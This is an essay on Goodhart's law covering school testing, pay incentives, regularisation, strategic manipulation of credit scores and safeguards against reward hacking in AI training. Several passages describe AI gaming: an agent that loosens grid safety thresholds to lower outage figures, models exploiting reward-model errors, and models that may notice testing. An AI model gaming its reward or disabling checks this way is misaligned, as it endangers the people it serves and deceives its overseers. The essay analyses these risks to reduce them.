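A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that is unlikely to be in models' training data. When it came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while similar models scored above 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith treat the contrast as striking, though they concede that the new problems are longer and harder. The ImageNet replication is a reason for more caution than they show. Its test was carefully matched to the original, yet models scored 11 points lower, mainly because the pictures were less clear. Nobody tried to match the two SWE-bench tests,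 so we cannot work out from the gap between them how much of the older score came from memorisation.

Using another AI model to mark answers avoids rigid tests but introduces new errors. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and Hardt notes that they also tend to favour their own. Developers can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements. But Hardt reports that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

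### Checking school results with a second test

Schools have faced the same problem for longer, and sometimes have a better check. They can compare marks on a high-stakes test, which has consequences for pupils, teachers or schools, with marks on a low-stakes test of the same subject, which nobody has a reason to prepare pupils for. If pupils have learned more, their marks should rise on both.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began rewarding schools or intervening in them based on their results on a new state test. In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared those results with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that had no consequences for schools. Scores on the state test rose quickly, but on the federal test the gains in mathematics were much smaller, and reading scores for the younger pupils hardly changed.

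Chicago introduced penalties for low test scores in 1996. Pupils could be made to repeat a year, and schools could be put on probation. In a 2005 study, Brian Jacob found that mathematics and reading scores then rose sharply compared with Chicago's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils made no comparable gains on a low-stakes state test. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, preemptively held more pupils back, and spent less time on science and social studies, which did not count towards the penalties.

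A gap between two tests doesn't prove that the gains were empty, because school tests can also differ in what they cover. Suppose marks rise by 10 points on a state test and by 2 on a low-stakes one. If only half of the state syllabus appears on the low-stakes test, pupils could have improved by 2 points on the shared half and by 18 on the rest, and both results would be accurate. Pupils may also try less hard when a test doesn't matter. Jacob therefore looked at individual questions, and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from greater effort on the day, which was real but wasn't what the city wanted to increase.

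The Ladder would not have helped in Kentucky or Chicago. It hides the small differences in scores that contestants need to discover which guesses were right. Teachers can teach to a test without that feedback if they know that the test matters and roughly what kind of question it contains.

### What a company or regulator would need

Few companies have a second test ready, but they can make one. A company that plans to pay its technicians a bonus for each boiler they service could send inspectors to a random sample of those boilers a month after the service. The inspections should begin before the bonus does, since otherwise the company cannot tell whether the bonus changed anything. The inspectors' pay should not depend on what they find.

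The sample does not need to be large. If the fault rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent after the bonus begins, and the company inspects 400 boilers before and 400 after, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. Judging individuals is much harder, because with 20 inspections each, a careful technician would have one fault and a careless one two. The company can therefore find out whether its bonus scheme works long before it can work out which technicians to reward.

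Regulators can sometimes use figures that exist for another purpose. Behn and colleagues, for example, checked German banks' risk estimates against the interest rates on the same loans. But if a supervisor began to set capital requirements by interest rates, a bank could make a loan look safer by charging a lower rate and a higher fee. On a one-year loan of £1 million, it could earn the same £50,000 by charging 3 per cent interest and a £20,000 fee instead of 5 per cent interest.

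Paying technicians for good inspection results may well be an improvement on paying them by the number of boilers, because inspections measure care better. A similar change was an improvement at Safelite, where installers had to fix their own faults. But the technicians will then concentrate on whatever the inspectors look at, and the company will lose its independent evidence about everything else. It will need another check, not tied to pay, to find out whether good inspection results still indicate careful work.

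A check with no consequences would waste money. The company can avoid this by applying the consequences to the scheme instead of to individuals, for example by cutting everyone's bonus if faults rise. In a firm with 50 technicians, each is responsible for about a fiftieth of the result and has little to gain from influencing it alone. That protection is weaker if there are only three technicians, or if all 50 like the bonus and agree to be careful in the weeks when inspectors come.

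## Do penalties and weaker incentives help?

A smaller bonus would give the technicians less reason to put on a show for the inspectors. Regularisation applies a similar idea to overfitting.

### Ridge and lasso

A linear model multiplies each feature of a person or thing by a number, called its slope, and adds up the results and a constant to make a prediction. Ordinary least squares picks the slopes with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training data. Ridge regression instead minimises

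sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared slopes),

and the lasso minimises

sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the slopes' absolute sizes).

The statistician chooses λ, and a larger λ produces smaller slopes. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and least squares gives them slopes of 2 and 0.3. A ridge penalty that halves the first slope also halves the second, leaving 1 and 0.15. The lasso takes the same amount off each slope, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, the slopes become 1.5 and 0, and the second feature drops out of the model.

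Shrinking an estimate towards zero can reduce its average squared error, even though it adds bias. Suppose a slope has a true value of 1, and its least-squares estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 1. Its average squared error is then 1. If the statistician halves every estimate, the average estimate is 0.5, and this bias contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the average squared error. The variance falls to a quarter of its old value and contributes another 0.25. The total is 0.5, half that of the unbiased estimate.

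With one feature, ridge multiplies the least-squares slope by

S / (S + λ),

where S is the sum of the feature's squared distances from its mean. Halving was the best choice in the example, and it means that λ equals S. With 100 times as much data, S would be 100 times as large, and the same λ would shrink the slope by only 1 per cent. The penalty fades as sampling error does.

### When people respond to the slopes

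Charles Goodhart himself later helped to connect these penalties to his law. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a linear model to honest data and then publishes it. The next group of people know the slopes and want high predictions. Changing a feature by m costs a person (c/2)m², so each further unit costs more than the last. If the score pays b per unit, the person chooses m to maximise

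bm − (c/2)m².

The derivative is b − cm, so the best choice is m = b/c. This raises the prediction by b × b/c = b²/c and costs the person b²/(2c). If the slope is negative, the person lowers the feature instead, and the prediction still rises by b²/c. The results for c = 1 and slopes of 0.5 and 2 are as follows.

| Slope | Change in the feature | Rise in the prediction | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
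| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both features | | 4.25 | 2.125 |

The second slope is four times as large as the first and inflates the prediction 16 times as much. If every feature is equally hard to change, the total bias is the sum of the squared slopes divided by c, and ridge penalises that same sum of squares. Halving both slopes would cut the bias from 4.25 to about 1.06.

A statistician who already wants to shrink the slopes to reduce sampling error therefore has a second reason to do so, but the usual way of choosing λ does not account for it. Statisticians normally pick the λ that predicts best on held-out parts of the original data. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this check cannot detect the bias from manipulation, because nobody was manipulating the held-out data either.

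The lasso suits a different case, in which people can very easily change a feature by up to one unit but find anything larger prohibitively hard. Everyone will then move every feature with a nonzero slope by one unit, whatever the size of the slope. The bias is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, or 2.5 in the example.

Neither penalty fits when how hard it is to change a figure depends on the percentage change, which may be more realistic for company accounts. A company with profits of £10 million can perhaps add £1 million about as easily as one with £1 million can add £100,000. The bias then differs from company to company, so a sum of slopes can't capture it.

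Hennessy and Goodhart's main remedy is to correct the model for the manipulation it will cause, rather than to shrink its slopes. In the example with slopes of 0.5 and 2, every prediction is too high by 4.25, so the statistician can subtract 4.25 from the constant and keep the slopes. With percentage costs, the slopes have to change. If the true slope is 0.55 and a published slope of 0.5 leads everyone to exaggerate by 10 per cent, the prediction is 0.5 × 1.1x = 0.55x, which is correct. More generally, a statistician who knows what manipulation costs can take each candidate set of slopes, work out how people would respond to it, alter the training data to match, and only then measure the errors.

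The mathematical link between ridge regression and Goodhart's law is therefore real but narrow. A ridge penalty reduces the bias but doesn't remove it completely, as correcting the constant would. A bias that is the same for everyone also doesn't change anyone's rank, so a lender that approves the top half of applicants would choose the same people with or without it.

Smaller slopes do reduce waste, however. Each person in the example spends 2.125 on manipulation that gains nothing once the statistician corrects for it, but the correction would leave anyone who stopped alone with a score 4.25 too low. Halving the slopes cuts this spending to about 0.53. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted this spending would choose a larger penalty than a statistician who cared only about accuracy.

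### Why a decision-maker should underuse the data

Correcting the constant works only because everyone manipulates by the same amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study people who differ in how well they can game a rule. One of their examples is a search engine that is meant to rank websites by quality but has only signals that the owners can influence.

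Suppose each site has a quality q and a gaming skill g, which are unrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The engine gives the signal a weight of w, and owners game more when the weight is larger, so the signal is

x = q + wg.

The engine's score is wx. It differs from the true quality by w²g − (1 − w)q, so the average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

| Weight on the signal | Average squared error | Weight that would best fit the resulting data |
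|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Fitting the rule to honest data gives a weight of 1, but once owners respond, this is no better than ignoring the signal. An engine that keeps refitting its rule, like the lender that updated its score every year, will settle at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59. A small cut from 0.68 hardly worsens the fit, because 0.68 is the best weight for the data at that point, and it makes the data more informative, because owners game less.

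The engine has to commit to 0.59, even though its own data will show that 0.74 would now fit better. If owners expect it to refit, they will game more. Commitment is harder for a single bank in a competitive market, which would bear the whole cost of using credit data less than its rivals do but have little effect on how borrowers behave. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to settle at the refitted weight, and suggest that a government might improve on it.

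The calculation assumes that the engine already knows all the averages and variances, so more data would not raise the best weight. Frankel and Kartik say that their case for shrinking the slope is "orthogonal to concerns about model overfitting".

It also has exceptions. A college may value both the knowledge a student already had and the ability to prepare for a test. In the example above, if gaming skill makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the decision-maker is looking for, the best weight is higher than the refitted one, because stronger incentives reveal more about that skill.

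Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, found another exception. Suppose borrowers can either add exactly 10 points to a measure or leave it alone. If half of them add the points, a reading of 70 could be a true 70 or a 60 with 10 points added. If all of them do, the lender can subtract 10 from every reading. They show that when the measure predicts repayment strongly enough, a lender that cares only about accuracy may do best with a steeper slope on the measure, which pushes all borrowers to manipulate it at their own expense.

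### A scoring rule tested in Kenya

All these corrections depend on how easily people can change each feature, which researchers can measure. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use mobile-phone records to decide who gets a loan. The researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them rewards.

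The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change one behaviour at a time, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer text messages. Participants found it easier to change what they sent than what they received, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much that length varied.

The researchers then built a rule that accounts for these changes. They chose the slopes that give the smallest prediction errors *after* people have responded to them, which moves weight away from behaviours that are easy to fake. If all behaviours are equally easy to fake, this shrinks the slopes together, much as ridge does. If some are easier to fake than others, an ordinary penalty may do the opposite of what the lender needs. Suppose the number of texts sent has a slope of 2 and is easy to fake, while a behaviour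 that is hard to fake has a slope of 1. A lasso penalty that takes 1 off each slope will remove the hard-to-fake behaviour and keep the number of texts.

A simulation in the same study shows how large the difference can be. Björkegren and colleagues chose it to illustrate failure, so its errors are not typical.

| Rule | Slope on the easily faked feature | Error if nobody games it | Error after gaming |
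|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| Refitted 1,000 times, using all past data | 0.49 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates gaming | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| The same rule with wrong cost estimates | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The rule that anticipates gaming performs much worse than least squares on honest data, so a lender that compared them on held-out records would wrongly choose least squares. Refitting eventually produces nearly the same rule, but only after the lender has made some very bad decisions. If the lender refits using only the latest data, the slope never settles and alternates between too high and too low.

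In the real experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, then roughly $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. When the researchers disclosed how the rules worked, performance fell by 23 per cent on average for the standard rules, but by only about 8 per cent for the rules that anticipated gaming. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which Björkegren and colleagues have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

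This is good evidence that a lender can measure manipulation costs and use them to build a better rule, but weaker evidence about how long the rule would last. The cost estimates came from people working alone for small rewards, whereas borrowers who want a large loan might share tricks or install an app that makes the calls for them. The simulation's last row shows that wrong cost estimates can undo much of the benefit, although the rule still did far better than least squares.

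### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Developers of language models usually penalise the distance between the trained model and the original one, rather than the size of its parameters. They maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model.

A reward model is trained mainly on answers like those the original model gives, so its scores are more trustworthy for such answers. With a KL penalty of weight λ for moving away from the original model, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

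Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and the penalty's weight, λ, is 1. If the reward model rates this answer 10 points above all the others, the trained model will give it about 2 per cent of the time. If the lead is 20 points, the trained model will give it more than 99 per cent of the time. Doubling λ brings this back down to about 2 per cent, but a lead of 40 points would raise it to more than 99 per cent again.

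So whether the penalty works depends on how large the reward model's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while keeping its KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

To see how, suppose the errors follow the power law from the hiring example, where the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Now suppose we change the model so that a fraction 10/t of its answers have errors above t, and keep everything else the same.

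| Threshold t | Answers above it before | Answers above it after | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

For comparison, best-of-4 selection has a KL divergence of 0.64. In the last row, the model gives a hugely overrated answer once in a million attempts, and this alone raises its average score by 15 points. If the scoring errors are unrelated to the goal, its answers are no better than before. This can't happen with light-tailed scores, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small rise in the average score.

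The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would score too highly. Using the best text from that search in 1 per cent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails did not seem to be a practical problem for these reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text.

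Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee for light tails assumes that a reward model's errors do not depend on the quality of the answer. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors do depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

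Developers could also cap the score, which removes heavy tails. But a cap can introduce a new error into the proxy. For example, a trading system whose reward is capped at a gain or loss of £1 million has no reason to prefer losing £1 million to losing £1 billion.

### A stricter penalty

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average, over what the original system does, of

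(new probability / original probability − 1)².

Squaring the ratio puts a very large penalty on turning a rare event into a common one. Across the three rows of the last table, the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about a billion.

We can derive the guarantee behind this penalty in a few lines. Measure the score and the goal in standard deviations from their averages under the original system, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

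score = r × goal + √(1 − r²) × other,

where "other" is uncorrelated with the goal and also has a standard deviation of 1. If the chi-squared divergence is D, training can raise the average of "other" by at most √D. It follows that

gain in goal ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²)D)) / r.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the gain in score and the divergence are both 1, the goal must rise by at least 0.5. This guarantee holds even if the error depends on the goal, unlike the guarantee for light tails.

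Laidlaw and colleagues also propose that the penalty compare how often the old and new systems end up in each situation. In tasks with many steps, developers often compare the actions the two systems choose at each step. But a delivery robot that takes one wrong turn and then drives normally has changed only one action, and it may spend the rest of the day in the wrong town. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness with heavy tails even when developers use it to compare situations, so the switch to chi-squared also matters.

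But the penalty treats rare good behaviour like rare bad behaviour. Suppose a model finds a brilliant proof once in a million attempts and training raises this to one in two. The KL divergence is only about 6, but the chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. A chi-squared penalty strict enough to rule out the overrated answers would therefore also rule out the proof. Developers also need to estimate r, which requires measuring the goal on at least a sample of the original system's behaviour.

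### Is weak pay the same remedy?

The formula for the best bonus under risk, from the economics of pay, has the same form as ridge regression. With one feature x and an outcome y, both measured from their means, the two are

ridge slope = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

best bonus = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²),

where r is now the employee's dislike of risk. In both, noise adds a term to the denominator and makes the best response weaker. If the company averages its measure over more months, σ² falls and the best bonus rises, just as a ridge slope recovers when data accumulate.

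But the bonus rises only as far as f·g/|g|², because more data do not reduce the distortion. With 100 times as much data, a statistician should nearly remove a ridge penalty. The boiler company could already count the boilers exactly, so more data give it no reason to change its bonus.

Shrinkage helps even less when the proxy points the wrong way. If the lender that judged loans by their first year halved its slope for low early payments, its score would still favour those loans, though less strongly, when it should count low early payments against them.

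Smaller slopes reduce gaming only if they also reduce the reward for it. If a lender halves every slope but still approves the top half of applicants, their order and the benefit of moving up a place stay the same, so applicants have just as much reason to game the score. Smaller slopes reduce gaming in Frankel and Kartik's search engine model because what each website receives is proportional to its score. A lender that chooses by rank would have to make the difference between success and failure smaller, for instance by offering a smaller loan to applicants just below the cut-off.

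### Fees and taxes as regularisation

In his essay, Sohl-Dickstein suggests regularising society. His examples are a small charge for every email, court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files, progressive taxes, and a tax on each bit of information companies store about their users. He argues that regularisation does not need to target bad behaviour directly, because in machine learning almost any penalty on unusual behaviour works well.

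That is roughly right for sampling error, which doesn't change in response to the penalty. But people look for ways around a penalty, so an untargeted one tends to fall on whoever finds it hardest to avoid.

A company could avoid most of the court fee by dividing its lawsuits among subsidiaries. At £10 times the square of the number of lawsuits, a company that files 100 pays £100,000, but 100 subsidiaries that file one each pay £1,000 in total. Ridge has the same loophole, since splitting a slope of 2 equally between two identical features cuts the penalty from 4 to 2. However, a fitting procedure cannot add copies of a feature to its own data. The fee would also charge a charity with 100 valid claims as much as a company with 100 baseless ones. A statistician can check whether a penalty has removed too much by testing the model on held-out data, whereas a government would have to try the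 fee in some courts and compare them with others.

The email charge is more promising. At a tenth of a penny per message, someone who sends 30 a day would pay about £11 a year, while a spammer who sends 10 million a day would pay £10,000 a day. Spam is profitable only in enormous quantities, so the charge is well targeted. Economists would recommend it as a price for a nuisance even without the comparison with overfitting.

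Progressive taxes reduce the reward for unusual success, however people achieve it, so they would weaken the incentive both to sell bad loans and to make better windscreens. As with the technician's bonus, whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much useful work people would do anyway.

The tax on stored information would itself be a misspecified proxy. A one-minute video can take up 100 million bits, but a single bit can record whether someone has HIV. A company could avoid most of the tax by deleting its users' old videos while keeping their diagnoses.

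## Does it help to stop early or limit the optimiser?

A penalty constrains an optimiser from the start, while early stopping lets it run freely and then halts it, usually when a held-out measure of the goal starts to get worse.

In simple models the two remedies do much the same thing. Suppose a modeller fits one slope by starting at zero and, at each step, covering a tenth of the remaining distance to the least-squares value. After t steps the slope is

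(1 − 0.9^t) × least-squares slope.

Stopping after seven steps gives about half the least-squares slope, as does a ridge penalty with λ equal to S. Like ridge, early stopping is well suited to dealing with sampling error, but it is harder to use against a misspecified proxy.

### What early stopping needs

The held-out measure has to track the goal. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment with legal questions, scoring fresh questions with the same reward would not have revealed the fall in accuracy, because the reward did not depend on whether the answers were right. The developers needed to check correctness directly, at least occasionally.

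The checks also have to be precise enough to detect a small decline. Suppose people judge 400 answers at each check and approve 80 per cent of them. The standard error is 2 percentage points, so a fall to 78 per cent would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 answers per check, the developer would usually notice the fall.

Finally, the decline has to be slow. The best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues' formula declines slowly, so a developer who stopped late would lose little. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a case where the decline is sudden. An AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its reward depends partly on having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. The grid might then appear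 to improve every month until a catastrophic blackout. An operator who waited for the outage figures to get worse would stop the agent too late.

### Stopping without seeing the goal

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping rule that works without monitoring the goal during training. They first measured how often over-optimisation occurs in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent must cross. For each world they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random reward in different proportions. They then trained agents on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure.

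The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. That figure includes very small falls, and in follow-up tests the average fall was less than 3 per cent of the difference between the worst and best possible behaviour. It is also a poor guide to how often real systems fail, because the experiments made rewards by blending random numbers, and people don't design real rewards that way. When the proxy was further from the true reward, over-optimisation was worse and the peak tended to come earlier.

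Karwowski and colleagues explain this with geometry, representing each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The agent's total reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that situation, so every reward function corresponds to a direction, and behaviour further in that direction earns more. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces.

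Suppose a garden robot spends x hours a day mowing and y hours weeding, up to a total of 10. The proxy rewards only mowing. The robot starts at 2 hours of mowing and 5 of weeding, and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The table compares an owner who cares mostly about weeds with one who cares mostly about the lawn.

| Stage | Mowing (x) | Weeding (y) | Goal of x + 2y | Goal of x + ½y |
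|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 12 | 4.5 |
| The day is full | 5 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first the robot has spare time, and both owners' goals rise. Once the day is full, the robot has reached a face of the solid and can only move along it, mowing more by weeding less. This face is at 45 degrees to the proxy's direction. The first owner's goal, about 63 degrees from the proxy, falls along the face, while the second owner's, about 27 degrees away, keeps rising. In a solid with many faces, the path bends further from the proxy at each new face, so the risk that an owner's goal will fall grows with optimisation pressure.

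The stopping rule follows from the same picture. Suppose the path has bent to an angle φ from the proxy, so the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. If the goal is at most θ from the proxy, then in the worst case it is φ + θ from the path. It starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when

cos φ < sin θ.

The developer should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change drops below sin θ times its fastest rate. In the garden example, the proxy gains at 0.71 times its fastest rate along the face. The first owner should stop the robot when the day is full, because θ is 63 degrees and sin θ is 0.89. The second should let it continue, because θ is 27 degrees and sin θ is 0.45.

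When to stop depends on θ, an angle between proxy and goal like the one in Baker's theory of pay. Developers might estimate it beforehand by asking experts to score a sample of behaviour. If the first owner wrongly believes that her goal is within 27 degrees of the proxy, the robot will stop weeding altogether and she will end up worse off than at the start. If the second owner allows for an angle of 63 degrees, he will stop at 7.5 when he could have reached 10.

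With the correct angle, the rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it often stopped too soon. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in randomly generated worlds to 44 per cent in the worlds with a cliff. The trend line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the experiments where over-optimisation occurred implies that stopping early gave a higher true reward on average only when it prevented a fall of more than about 21 per cent of the possible range. In most of these worlds, therefore, stopping early lost more true reward than over-optimisation would have. Karwowski and colleagues accept that the rule can do worse than unrestricted training and recommend it where avoiding a decline is essential.

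They also sketch a less wasteful version. When the rule says to stop, the developer collects better information about the true reward, which reduces θ, and then continues training. They prove that this ends at the best behaviour if the information can be made accurate enough. It is more practical than remeasuring the goal at every step, because the developer needs new information only when the proxy could begin to mislead.

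### Choosing at random from the good options

Another way to limit an optimiser is to stop it from always taking the option with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper on what she called quantilizers. Her motivating example, in *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a system that tries to win money on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash.

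A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often each action occurs. If q is 1, it imitates the traders. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the traders. For any harm that is never negative, this gives

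expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary actions.

Suppose one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash costing £1 billion, so the expected harm is £1,000 per trade. If the proxy ranked those trades above all others, a maximiser would choose one every time. Even then, a quantilizer with q at 10 per cent would choose one at most once in 100,000 trades, so its expected harm would be at most £10,000 per trade.

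This limit is firmer than the one the KL penalty in the previous section provides, because it holds however large the error in the score is. Best-of-n selection has the same kind of limit, since it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

The bound gives less protection when the ordinary behaviour it starts from already includes harmful actions. Suppose sales staff lie in 5 per cent of their calls, and those calls bring in the most sales. A quantilizer that copies the top 10 per cent of calls will lie in half of its own calls. Like the chi-squared penalty, the quantilizer also limits rare good actions as strictly as rare bad ones.

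Repetition also weakens the bound. Suppose a disastrous scheme requires a particular trade on each of five days in a row, and an ordinary trader makes each of these trades on one day in 100. The trader would complete the scheme by accident once in 10 billion attempts. If the quantilizer chooses afresh every day, each trade can become 10 times as likely, and the whole scheme 100,000 times as likely. Choosing all five days' trades at once would restore the limit of 10, but the quantilizer would then need a distribution of ordinary five-day plans instead of single trades. It is easy to sample 100 answers from a language model and return one of the best 10 at random, but according to a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

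### Why a capable agent might do worse than an ignorant one

Marklund and colleagues argue that some limit of this kind is necessary when a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their example, a humanoid robot with a randomly set controller falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen reward would be far more dangerous, because it would be skilled enough to rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

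A real objective contains some information about what people want, so the paper calculates how much it needs to make the outcome safe. In its simplest example, with numbers added for illustration, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer must write the objective before knowing which. The agent will then produce whichever outcome in that group scores highest.

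With an uninformative objective, the top outcome in each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe. Raising this to one half takes at least

½ log₂(0.5/0.001) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

of information per group, or about 4 billion bits in all. A person who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues used 100,000. With too little information, the agent will produce an unsafe outcome more than half of the time. An agent that acts at random will do better, provided that random actions are safe at least half of the time.

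That last condition is an assumption, and so is the independence between outcomes. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other, so someone who learned that a blackout in March was bad still wouldn't know whether a blackout in April was bad. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped into clusters, with every outcome in a cluster having the same value. They argue that clustering hardly helps if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances.

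This seems doubtful for broad clusters, because there are many ways to keep the lights on safely and at least one will usually be available. If some cluster is attainable half of the time, the minimum in the example falls from 4 billion bits to about 8. The theorem then no longer shows that a safe objective is impractical, although 8 bits might not be enough. The claim that the results apply to any objective from current industrial methods is therefore too strong.

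The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to question this, although it discusses the state of the world and not the theorem. People have long shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, so the world an agent starts in reveals a good deal about their preferences. The outcomes the agent can reach from there probably do too.

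The later paper also uses a better baseline. Random behaviour is harmless if it only makes a robot fall over, but it is dangerous in a car on a motorway, so the paper instead compares the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. It measures harm by how far the agent moves the world from that baseline towards a state unrelated to human preferences. In a small grid example, the baseline is worth 7.8 and the unrelated state is worth 0. An agent that achieves 7.5 has done 4 per cent of the full damage, like a robot that breaks a vase, and one that achieves 3.9 has done half.

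If a fully capable agent is dangerous and a random one is useless, there may be a useful level of capability in between. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They penalise an agent for moving away from the best uninformed behaviour, much as developers penalise a language model for moving away from the original model. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and penalty strength will make the agent do better than that starting behaviour, provided only that some of the equally promising starting behaviours turn out better than others.

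The proof shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's actual proxy is suitable, and the improvement could be tiny. It also gives no way to find the right strength for the penalty. A developer could search for it by gradually relaxing the penalty and monitoring performance on the goal, but, as with early stopping, this works only if performance declines slowly and the damage can be undone. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn what people want while the agent acts, since their theorem covers only objectives fixed in advance.

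### When people know where the limit is

A developer's plan to stop a training run after 10,000 steps does not affect the earlier steps, though this may become less true of models that can detect when developers are testing them. She can even train for 20,000 steps, find that performance on the goal peaked halfway, and restore a copy saved at that point. People, by contrast, anticipate a limit and may change what they do long before they reach it.

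A cap on a bonus is a stopping rule for employees, and it can work well. At a bonus of 4.5 per boiler, the technician in the earlier example rushed, and her work was worth only 10 to the company. If the company stopped paying the bonus after the sixth boiler, she would service six with more care, and her work would be worth 18, as much as under the best uncapped bonus.

Managers can get around a cap more easily, because they have some choice about when to report profits. Suppose a manager receives 10 per cent of annual profit above £5 million, but profit above £10 million doesn't count. The company makes £12 million this year and will make £8 million next year, so honest reports would earn her £500,000 and then £300,000. If she overstates this year's expected bad debts and moves £2 million of profit into next year, she will earn £500,000 in both years. The cap has made the accounts less accurate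 without changing how much the company makes.

The accounting researcher Paul Healy reported in 1985 that managers whose profits had passed the cap tended to make accounting choices that deferred income. Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan found the same thing at the cap in 1995, using confidential details of companies' bonus plans. A company could base the bonus on two years' combined profit, so that managers would gain nothing by moving income from the first year to the second. They would still be tempted to defer income at the end of the second year, though half as often.

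Stock exchanges use a stopping rule called a circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices fall too far. The pause is meant to give investors time to calm down. But an investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck with shares, and enough early sales will cause the halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a rule that halts trading when prices reach a limit. With the rule, prices became much more volatile and trading surged as prices neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Investors in the model can hold shares with borrowed money only while the market is open, so they have a reason to reduce their holdings before a halt. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) also predicts higher volatility near the limit,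 using a different model in which investors anticipate a halt.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that suspended trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell by 5 per cent shortly after 1.10 pm. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within about six minutes, and the market closed. After a second early closure that week, regulators abandoned the rule from 8 January.

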